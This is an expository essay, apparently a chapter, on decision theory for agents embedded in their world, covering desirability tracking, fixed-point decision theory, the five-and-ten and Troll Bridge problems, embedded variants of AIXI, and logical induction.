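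Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, defends a view closer to Joyce's by distinguishing what is certain from what is impervious to our decisions. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but she has no decision to make about it. Hieronymi thinks someone can also be certain what she will do and still have to decide. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure she will, and the woman is certain of it too because she trusts her friend's judgement, but she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As the reasons become clearer, she doesn't have to forget the prediction, and she may well conclude that her friend knows her well.

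According to Hieronymi, predictions and decisions answer different questions and rest on different reasons. A player can predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it because she would gain from losing. Hieronymi therefore sees no need for the Kantian idea that we predict and decide from separate standpoints.

The adoption case is persuasive, but a friend's word seldom justifies a credence of exactly 1. If the woman's credence is 0.99, she can still imagine learning something that would stop her, which is all Herrmann's account requires. The two views conflict only if her credence is exactly 1. In that case Herrmann sides with Levi and holds that an agent who has taken everything into account knows what she will do and has nothing left to decide. Until then she is uncertain, because she may still learn something that matters, perhaps only the result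 of her own thinking.

Levi's argument concerns only the choice an agent is making now, and he allowed that she can predict her later ones. Such predictions are often useful. White describes a person who wants to call her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel if she does, so she may do better not to call. But predictions can also become excuses. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He reveals a friend's secret to impress a popular crowd, on the grounds that he would have let it out eventually. White objects that Pierre profits from his own weakness, while Hieronymi objects that he acts on reasons he himself considers poor. Neither White nor Hieronymi would object in the same way if Pierre told the secret now because he would otherwise reveal it later and do more harm.

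### Desirability tracking

Herrmann proposes that control is reflected in how an agent expects her credences to respond to news. If she controls something, she expects her credence in it to follow its desirability. A farmer who learns that her roof leaks wants to repair it, and she also thinks it more likely that she will. If she learns that her crops are dry, she wants rain more than before but doesn't think it any more likely.

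To make this exact, let E be something the agent might learn and L(E) the event that she learns it. E can be true without her finding out. U(A | E) is the desirability of A given E. Take a set of alternatives of which exactly one will come true. The set meets the condition of strong desirability tracking if, for each alternative A, there is some E that she might learn such that:

1. given E, A is more desirable than every other alternative; and
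2. P(A | L(E)) = 1.

In addition, if any news E that she might receive makes an alternative the most desirable, E must also make that alternative certain. E can be trivially true, so this condition covers the act she would choose if she learned nothing.

Herrmann's example comes from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion must decide whether to fight the young god Apollo, whose sister Artemis may come to help. Hyperion asks the prophetess Phoebe, who never errs but may ignore him. We can give fighting Apollo alone a utility of 10, fighting both siblings −10 and staying away 0, and set the probability that Apollo is alone at 0.6. If Phoebe ignores Hyperion, fighting has expected utility 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so he fights.

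| | Probability | What Hyperion does |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis will join, and Phoebe tells him | 0.2 | Stays away |
| Artemis will join, but Phoebe ignores him | 0.2 | Fights |
| Apollo will be alone, and Phoebe tells him | 0.3 | Fights |
| Apollo will be alone, but Phoebe ignores him | 0.3 | Fights |

Hyperion's credence that he will stay away is 0.2. It rises to 0.5 given that Artemis will join, and to 1 given that he learns she will join. Staying away is also the more desirable act if she joins, so it meets both requirements when he learns that she will. When he learns nothing, fighting meets both requirements. He is then certain to fight, and fighting has an average desirability of (0.2 × −10 + 0.6 × 10)/0.8 = 5, compared with 0 for staying away. By this test, he takes himself to have complete control over whether he fights.

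Many agents have only partial control. Herrmann mentions a runner who decides to run a marathon but has evidence that she may lose her nerve. The weak condition replaces the second requirement with

P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E).

The condition requires that A be more probable given that the agent learns E than given only that E is true. Suppose Hyperion sometimes fought out of habit, so he stayed away only 80 per cent of the time when Phoebe warned him. His credence in staying away would then be 0.4 given that Artemis will join, and 0.8 given that he learns she will. With three or more alternatives, the condition also requires that none of the others become more probable. Otherwise the worst alternative might become more probable along with the best, and the agent could be worse off overall.

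The "blackbox" condition is for an agent who can't say which alternatives she influences or how. It requires that, for everything she might learn,

U(L(E)) > U(E).

The agent expects things to go strictly better if she learns E than if E is simply true. When Artemis joins, Hyperion averages −5, because he fights half the time. When he learns that she will join, he stays away and gets 0. But learning that Apollo will be alone gets Hyperion no more than he gets when Apollo is simply alone, because he would have fought anyway. Requiring a strict improvement therefore seems too demanding.

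### Control as a feature of uncertainty

In each possible world Hyperion either fights or stays away, so he doesn't have two options in any single world. His control appears only when we consider his uncertainty over all the worlds together, where staying away is correlated with hearing about Artemis. Herrmann compares this with de Finetti's account of chance. De Finetti didn't believe that a coin has a chance of landing heads, but he proved that a person whose credences have a certain symmetry will behave as if the coin had such a chance and she didn't know its value.

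Herrmann replaces the "genuine alternatives" of Sellars's objection with alternatives the agent is uncertain about. Her deliberation can then affect the outcome even if there is never a moment at which she could really have done otherwise. Levi distinguished rational agents from "rational automata", which can predict their own choices. Herrmann accepts that his account may describe only the automata, and suggests that naturalism may require accepting this limitation.

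He leaves open whether desirability tracking is sufficient for control. The blackbox condition probably isn't sufficient, because a person who just likes knowing the truth would satisfy it. The strong condition has a similar problem. Suppose Hyperion's father, Coelus, overhears everything Phoebe says and decides for Hyperion whether Hyperion fights. If Coelus always decides as Hyperion would have, every number in the example stays the same. Hyperion then meets the strong condition even if he knows that he doesn't control whether he fights.

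A remark of Frank Ramsey's suggests also requiring the agent to treat her present choice as irrelevant to everything in the past. Herrmann thinks this is too restrictive, because Suzie, who is certain that the ancient past determined which bet she takes, would not meet it. A more promising change is to replace the conditional probabilities with causal ones. If Coelus makes the decision, Hyperion's learning about Artemis doesn't cause him to stay away, so this version would give the right answer.

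A causal version might also help when an agent has control but fails the test. Suppose the woman with the umbrella hears a reliable forecast half the time. She leaves the umbrella at home if she hears that the day will be dry, and otherwise takes it. She has complete control over this. But because she leaves it only on dry days, leaving it has a desirability of 10 in Jeffrey's theory, while taking it has 5. By the strong condition, she should then be certain to leave it when she hears no forecast, but she is certain to take it. If we value leaving it by what it would cause, its value is only 4, and she passes the test. Herrmann raises the possibility of using causal desirability as well as causal probability, but leaves it for later work.

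### Beliefs that make themselves true

Hyperion's credences already connect his acts with what he might learn. A robot just switched on may have no such credences, and would have to discover which events depend on it. Abram Demski's essay *FixDT* describes fixed-point decision theory, in which this dependence is more direct. Scott Garrabrant developed most of the theory, with contributions from Demski, Herrmann and others.

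In the Harry Potter books, a traveller can reach a magical railway platform only by believing that she can walk through a wall. Whether she is sure that she can or sure that she can't, she is right. Accuracy therefore gives her no reason to choose one belief over the other, but she has an obvious reason to prefer the one that gets her to the train.

FixDT represents a belief as a function f from probabilities to probabilities. If the agent's credence in an event is p, then f(p) is how probable the event would be as a result. An ordinary belief about the weather is a constant function, because rain doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The agent follows two rules:

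1. It must settle on a credence p such that f(p) = p. Such a credence is a fixed point, and any other would refute itself.
2. If there are several fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

The box that flashes whichever colour the engineer doesn't predict has no fixed point. If she could instead type in a probability p for red, and the box flashed red with probability 1 − p, she could type 1/2 and be right. FixDT requires f to be continuous, with no jumps, which guarantees at least one fixed point. Demski defends this requirement as a limit on how exactly an agent can know itself.

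Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to respond to the robot's credence that the motor will run. When the robot settles on a credence, it also determines what the motor does. It needs no separate list of actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to its credences. This would close the gap in Jeffrey's theory, provided the robot could learn which parts of the world respond in this way.

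### What the robot can learn about its motor

Let p be the robot's credence that the motor will run, and suppose that the motor then runs with probability

f(p) = p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

| Credence p | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability f(p) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1 |

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 and keeps adjusting it to match what the motor does, the credence rises to 0.77, then 0.97, then almost 1. If it starts at 0.4, it falls towards 0. So 0 and 1 attract nearby credences, and 0.5 repels them.

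If it would be best for the motor to run half the time, the robot should choose 0.5 under the second rule. But the robot doesn't know f in advance, so it considers several hypotheses about f, gives more weight to those that have predicted well, and settles on a fixed point of their weighted average. It only observes whether the motor ran, not f(p) itself.

If the robot's hypotheses lead it to settle on a credence of 0.51, the motor will run about 53 per cent of the time. Hypotheses that raise its credence then predict better than those that return it to 0.5, so they gain weight. The robot settles on a higher credence next time, and the motor runs more often still. Experience therefore leads the robot away from 0.5. Near 1, the same process moves its credence towards 1, so it can learn that 1 is a fixed point.

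Even exactly at 0.5, the true hypothesis earns no credit for identifying a fixed point, because it recommends no change there. A false hypothesis can also rule out a fixed point without ever losing credit for it. Consider h(p) = p/2, which pulls every credence halfway to 0. If h and the true f have equal weight, the only fixed point of their average is 0. The robot settles there and the motor never runs, which is what both hypotheses predict. Running it all the time might be far better, but nothing the robot observes will count against h. (Agents that learn from experience have the same trouble with any action they never try.)

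Demski offers this as a reason for pessimism, not as a proof. He suggests that an agent may be able to learn attracting fixed points, which can be terrible, but not repelling ones, which can be wonderful.

### Borrowing from active inference

FixDT resembles active inference, a theory on which an agent moves by predicting its own movements. In active inference, however, the agent also biases its predictions towards success. If the robot did the same, its credences might move towards good outcomes, which would make those outcomes learnable. Demski considers two ways of adding this bias, but neither satisfies him.

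One option is to build it into the motor. Whether a fixed point attracts depends on the wiring, so an engineer can make a motor easy or hard to learn. Our motor in effect cubes the odds. If it took their cube root instead, a credence of 0.95 would make it run only 73 per cent of the time. The robot could then learn to run it half the time but not to turn it fully on or off. Another design would shift the robot's credences towards whatever outcome was better, so that only the best actions were fixed points. Demski objects that the motor would then need information about which outcomes are better. It might as well choose the best action itself, given the robot's beliefs, which brings us back to ordinary decision theory.

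The other way is to bias the credences. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. Its forecasts affect how many runs occur, and each week there are about 5 per cent more than it forecast. The reporters honestly raise their next forecast, which causes more runs, so the executives tell them to report 10 per cent fewer than they expect. Demski objects that the published numbers are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, because nobody is trying to make them accurate. He also objects that viewers may notice the bias and add the 10 per cent back. Biasing the numbers will work if the world responds to them as published, as a motor wired to them would. But depositors who know about the policy may respond to what they think the reporters believe.

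## A program that proves theorems about its own choice

FixDT's robot has to find out by trial what its motor will do. A program that can read its own source code, and the code of everything around it, can reason about its choice before making it, but this reasoning can lead it to take a five-dollar bill when a ten is available.

### Agents outside and inside the world

Many models of ideal choice avoid the problem by keeping the agent out of the world it acts on. A pure example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI sends out an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. Its environment is unknown, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that don't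 match its observations and rewards so far, then uses the rest to pick the action with the highest expected total reward.

Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the problem of artificial intelligence, though he called it a definition rather than an algorithm. No computer can compute AIXI exactly, but AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that a computer could run, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

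In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, their embedded agent, is part of the world she acts in. She has no fixed set of buttons, and she is too small to store a full model of that world, which may contain copies of her. Because she is made of the same material as everything else, she can change herself or be damaged.

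For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and choosing means finding the best input. Emmy has no such function because her action is part of her environment. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what makes it better than the ones she doesn't take.

### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem reduces Emmy's difficulty to a few lines of code. A program may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it values only money. It has its own source code and the code of a tiny universe, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. It spends some time searching for a proof of a statement of this form, where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10:

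"If I take five, I get x, and if I take ten, I get y."

If the program finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. If it searches long enough, it always takes the five, even though the obvious values are x = 5 and y = 10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to systems of proof, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, that can express statements about their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". According to Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. With □P for "P has a proof", the theorem is

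□(□P → P) → □P.

This is surprising, because "if P has a proof, then P is true" seems like something a system should be able to prove for every P. But a system that could prove "if 1 = 2 has a proof, then 1 = 2" could also prove that 1 = 2 has no proof, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the point to every statement P. The system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself.

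Now let P be "if I take five, I get 5, and if I take ten, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The program's search will then turn up this proof, or another in which x is greater than y.
3. The program therefore takes the five.
4. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The program doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever the part after "if" is false, so "if I take ten, I get 0" is true as well.
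6. Both halves of P are true. So if P has a proof, P is true.
7. The system can carry out this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
8. The program finds a proof of this kind and takes the five.

Strictly, a program with a limited search needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and Andrew Critch published one in 2019.

### Why the program believes nothing false

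Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but every line of it is correct. "If I take ten, I get 0" is true because the program doesn't take the ten, which makes any statement of the form "if I take ten, then X" true. The program can also prove "if I take ten, I get 10" from the code of the universe. The two statements are consistent, and together they imply only that the program won't take the ten. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the program more likely to find the spurious proof.

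The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the program takes the ten by default and the five when it finds a certain proof. It could instead act on the first proof it finds about both bills, taking whichever bill that proof shows to be better. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But if we replace the universe with one that always pays the same amounts and is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the program takes the five again.

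The program lacks an account of what would follow from an act that its own code rules out. Researchers call a claim of this kind a logical counterfactual. The counterfactuals in Suzie's bet on the past were easier to interpret, because we could imagine a neuron firing differently or a particle in a slightly different place. But a fixed program with a fixed input has only one mathematically possible output. There is no possible world in which it returns a different one, just as there is none in which 7 is even. Most theories of counterfactuals use only possible worlds, so they can't provide the account the program needs.

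Probabilities lead to the same gap. An agent that knows its own code and gives every logical truth probability 1 will be certain what it will do. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of any payoff given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined.

People see at once that the program should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we look at the problem from outside. We treat the payoff as a function of the program and can imagine plugging a different program into the same universe. The program is inside that universe and can't observe this function. A woman who knows she will take the ten may also have absurd thoughts about the alternative, for instance that she would have to be blind to take the five. These thoughts do her no harm because they concern the bill she is right to leave, while the program's absurd thought concerns the ten,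 which it should take.

### Adding doubt, defiance or chance

A machine that allows for hardware failure cannot be certain what it will do. This small doubt turns 0/0 into a proper ratio, but the answer may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because an agent with damaged circuits would do other harmful things. If this is why it goes left, it is choosing badly. The spurious proof can also survive some doubt. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

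Another repair makes the program defy predictions about its own choice. Before it considers payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take one of the bills, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that bill immediately. The box that flashes whichever colour the engineer didn't predict works the same way. Suppose the spurious statement P had a proof. The program can also prove that taking the ten pays $10, and the two results together prove that it won't take the ten. It would then take the ten, and P would be false. So as long as the system proves only truths, and the search for these proofs is long enough, the program will never find a proof of P.

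The rule is alarming because a program that proved it would not jump off a cliff would then jump. If the proof system is sound, this never happens, and the rule keeps the program from ruling out any of its acts. But the rule still doesn't explain what would follow from each act.

An agent that learns from experience can instead occasionally take an action at random (epsilon-exploration) and see what happens. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will sometimes take the ten and discover that this pays $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about the rest. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest a rule, much like the rule of defying proofs, that makes an agent take a different action when it is too sure which action it will take.

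An agent that explores learns what happens when it does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal. A random theft might pay well, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may see no point in punishing a single lapse, but an agent that planned to steal would not get the job. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random thefts would therefore greatly overestimate how well a policy of theft would pay.

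### The troll under the bridge

The Troll Bridge problem, which Demski credits to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, is aimed at agents that already have such repairs. A program can cross a bridge or stay put. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the program crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth -10. Nearly everyone believes that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so a program that uses them should cross.

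Suppose the program crosses if it finds a proof that it won't. If it finds no such proof, it checks whether it can prove that crossing would end in an explosion. It stays if it can and crosses if it can't. Let Q be the statement "if I cross, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose Q has a proof, and suppose the program crosses anyway.
2. The proof of Q would normally make it stay. So it must have found a proof that it wouldn't cross, and defied it.
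3. The system can check any finished run of the program, so it can also prove that the program does cross. It has now proved both, which makes it inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if Q has a proof, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q has a proof.
5. The program finds the proof and stays.

The program has again reasoned correctly and ended up with less than it could have. This time it has proved that crossing would be a sign of broken logic, and it treats that as a reason not to cross, without having ruled out the better act. A causal decision theorist would object that crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. A defender could answer that staying is sensible because only a broken reasoner would cross, but that is true only because the program stays whenever it finds this proof.

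Exploration can fail in a similar way. If the troll instead blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses at random, an agent that never crosses on purpose will see only explosions and will not learn that a deliberate crossing is safe.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor has explored two alternatives. One is to deny that there are facts about what a program would have got if the same code had returned something else. An agent can still reason about its options while it doesn't know what it will do. This avoids a bad theory of counterfactuals, but the program still needs a way to compare the two bills.

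The other is her idea of policy-dependent source code, in which "if I took the ten" means "if my code were of a kind that takes the ten", and such code would get $10. This gives the right answer for a consistent reason, because a different program could run in the same universe without contradiction. But it makes the past vary with the choice, and it leaves open how much else would have been different. For example, if a copy of the program is running in the next room, it is unclear whether the copy's code changes too.

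Taylor has also modelled the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, which treats statements as resources that an inference uses up. In ordinary logic, someone who proves B from A still has A. In linear logic, "a dollar yields a candy bar" consumes the dollar, as a vending machine does, so the buyer can't spend it again on gum. The simplest version of her model has two rules:

- Start yields the end of the problem and $5.
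- Start yields the end of the problem and $10.

The agent looks for the derivation that produces the most money, which also serves as its plan of action. Either rule is available at the start, but using one consumes the start and makes the other unusable. Unlike an ordinary "if" statement, the rule for the ten still describes the exchange that was on offer when the agent uses the other rule. It doesn't become trivially true, and its payoff doesn't change to nothing.

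However, this version assumes the two exchanges that the original program had to work out. The difficulty returns when we add that a particular piece of code makes the choice. If that code chooses the five, the exchange for the ten will never happen, and we have to explain in what sense it was available.

### Putting AIXI into its own world

Some recent work tries to adapt AIXI so that the agent is part of the world it acts in. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way of doing this. The hypotheses of their "joint AIXI" predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards, so each action is also evidence about which hypothesis is true. In effect, joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory.

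Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this pattern, because its hypotheses must also account for the actions, and no program could generate these sequences. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem because it takes its actions as given.

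The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. Joint AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if we rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment that a program could produce, even when an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

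An older approach gives the agent a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Benja Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles can exist. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. An AIXI agent with this oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach, but they note that it still assumes unlimited computation.

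Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a fuller theory for agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes", each of which covers both the agent's behaviour and everything around it. Their main results need two assumptions:

- **A grain of truth.** The agent gives some weight to the universe it is actually in, including its own behaviour there.
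- **A grain of uncertainty.** The agent gives every possible finite history a probability above zero, so it never completely rules out an action.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities. The grain of truth assumption is hard to satisfy, because changing an agent's hypotheses changes its behaviour, which the hypotheses must then cover. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, using an oracle that answers questions about the predictor's own probabilities.

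In one application of the theory, two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each cares only about the current round and doesn't know at first that the other is a copy. Let α be each agent's initial credence that the other is a copy, and m the initial probability that a randomly drawn strategy would defect forever against a defector. Both agents eventually cooperate if α is greater than m/(1 + m), and otherwise they always defect. If m is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. As the two keep making the same moves, each becomes more confident that it faces a copy, until its own cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate.

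Meulemans and colleagues present an agent's uncertainty about its own algorithm as an alternative to logical counterfactuals. They compare it with List's defence of free will. The agent's beliefs leave several futures open even if the true universe allows only one. This is close to Herrmann's view that an agent's options are alternatives she is uncertain about.

In the five-and-ten problem, the grain of uncertainty guarantees that the agent never has to divide by zero, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Meulemans and colleagues themselves describe Bayesian agents that are sure any departure from their present policy would be catastrophic. Such an agent never departs from its policy, so it sees nothing that could correct the belief, like FixDT's robot when it never runs its motor. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter had already described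 a similar problem in AIXI. Some starting weights make it misbehave drastically because it explores too little to lose its initial bias.

An agent offered the two bills every day could therefore satisfy both assumptions, correctly predict everything it saw, and still take the five forever, if it started with a strong enough belief that taking the ten leads to ruin. The theory is also far from anything we could build, because its ideal agents are not computable and must all share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to violate the grain-of-truth condition.

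### Finding the program's fault

The program that takes the five is hard to criticise with coherence conditions. It prefers more money to less, which is a complete and transitive ranking. If its axioms are consistent, it can't prove two statements that contradict each other, and being certain of what it has proved doesn't expose it to a Dutch book. Nobody pumps money out of it either, since it makes a single choice and keeps what it gets. A critic who objects that it chose the worse option, because ten dollars is better than five, has to say what taking the ten would have paid, and the program has a valid proof that "if I take ten, I get 0".

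A critic can compare programs instead of acts. A program that skipped the search and always took the ten would get $10 in the same universe. This criticism judges the original program by its own standard, because it values only money. The original program could check that the other program would get $10, since this is a theorem about a different piece of code and involves no impossible act. But the criticism is of the original program's design, and the flaw would not show up as a conflict among that program's beliefs and preferences.

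Taylor's account of testable beliefs suggests a more direct criticism of the program's choice. On that account, "if I take ten, I get 0" is false, because the program could refute it by taking the ten. Read as a material conditional, the statement is true, but only because the program doesn't take the ten, and the program wrongly used it to predict what taking the ten would bring. But this criticism assumes that the program could have taken the ten, even though its code ensures that it doesn't.

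## A reasoner that cannot finish its calculations

The program that takes the five has time to search for a proof. But most reasoners have to form beliefs and make choices before they finish their calculations, and the axioms of probability don't account for this.

Suppose a woman wonders whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Nobody has computed that digit, and probably nobody ever will. As far as she can tell, it could be any of the ten digits, so a credence of 0.1 seems sensible. But the digit is a 7 in every possible world or in none, so to be coherent she must have a credence of 1 or 0.

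### Logical omniscience

The axioms imply that if A entails B, a person's credence in B must be at least as high as her credence in A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that this is very demanding. If a certain digit of π is a 7, then every statement entails that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent person must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

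Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what she believes. No physical agent can achieve this, because its brain and its life are finite. Even unlimited time wouldn't be enough, because no algorithm can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. Every physical agent is therefore at fault by the standard of full coherence. This criticism is of little use, since it applies both to a careful mathematician and to someone who thinks that 1 + 1 = 3.

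A bookmaker who had computed the digit could also take money from her, just as an opponent could take money from the bettor who posted 50 cents on a complicated formula. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that this kind of Dutch book requires only that the bookmaker know a logical fact that the bettor doesn't.

Conditionalization doesn't help her, because it covers only new observations, and she could improve her credence about the digit by calculation alone. Ian Hacking and others proposed a looser rule, which requires her to respect the entailment from A to B only once she has proved it. But until she has a proof, this rule allows her to be 99 per cent sure that the digit is a 7 for no reason.

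### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a condition called logical induction, which is weaker than full coherence but still rules out many unreasonable credences. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in some formal language, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, it might have output every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

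The traders in this market are computer programs that use past prices to decide what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that the time a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process publishes a proof on day 20, the trader has risked no more than $10, and each of its shares is now worth $1. The trader then gains 50 cents a day forever.

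To define exploitation in general, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far and with the meanings of words such as "and" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a value on each day. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

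The labellings may contain mathematical errors that nobody has found yet. Some will make the distant digit of π a 7 and others a 3, so betting on either is risky. A trader can also profit from statements that deduction never settles. Suppose a theorem shows that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but neither can be proved on its own. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 on every remaining labelling.

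### Finding the prices

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the trades depend on the prices and the prices have to depend on the trades. For example, a statement could be true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would profit whatever the price is.

Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring a trader's orders to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

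Suppose two traders trade shares in a single statement at price p. The first buys 3 × (0.8 − p) shares and the second buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means a sale. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3, so the reasoner doesn't have to buy or sell anything.

With many statements, we can use a rule that raises a statement's price when the traders want to buy its shares on balance and lowers it when they want to sell, but keeps it between $0 and $1. Because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, some set of prices is a fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices, the traders on balance buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can earn them a profit. FixDT's robot similarly settles on a fixed point of its credences.

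The reasoner combines the traders into one "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and sets prices at or very near a fixed point. It also limits how much each trader can lose, since otherwise one trader's losses could offset another's profits. The supertrader can't make unlimited profits at these prices, so no trader within it can either.

### What the traders enforce

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many features of good reasoning from this one criterion. Their proofs typically describe a trader that could exploit the market if the feature were missing. For example, the price of each statement must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a high one. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the axioms of probability and that the price of every theorem approaches $1.

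A logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. This is a stronger achievement than full coherence in the limit alone, since a reasoner could eventually get every theorem right by waiting for its proof. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although nobody can prove this in general. The statement "for input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but the deductive process may need centuries to confirm it. The price of the nth such statement on day n still approaches $1. If it kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect its dollar and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

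When efficient programs can find no pattern, a logical inductor learns the overall frequency. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, which matches the credence the woman thought sensible at the start.

### What the guarantee leaves out

These results all concern the long run, and the proofs give only poor bounds on how long prices take to become sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. According to the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also sets no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will require.

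A more basic difficulty is that the criterion does not constrain prices over any finite period. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. A physical reasoner lasts only finitely many days, so no record of its credences could violate the criterion, strictly applied, although every physical agent violates full coherence.

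A critic can still apply the idea less strictly. If a simple trading program would have made steady profits by betting against someone's credences, she has probably missed a pattern she could have noticed. That is a fair criticism of a finite record, but the theory doesn't determine how much profit is too much or how hard she should have looked.

Some limits would remain even with a better algorithm. Will Sawin and Demski proved one such limit in 2013. It concerns conjectures like Goldbach's, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems reasonable to ask that a reasoner who checks more and more even numbers without finding an exception approach certainty that the conjecture is true. No computable method can meet this demand for all such conjectures if it must also avoid unfounded certainty and approach credences that are coherent even in a weak sense, and logical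 inductors do not meet it.

### Whether choice can be repaired the same way

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakened ban on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. The ordinary ban covers every Dutch book, however hard it is to find, while theirs covers only strategies that an efficient program could carry out. Money pumps play a similar role for preferences, so one might hope to adapt expected utility theory to limited agents in the same way.

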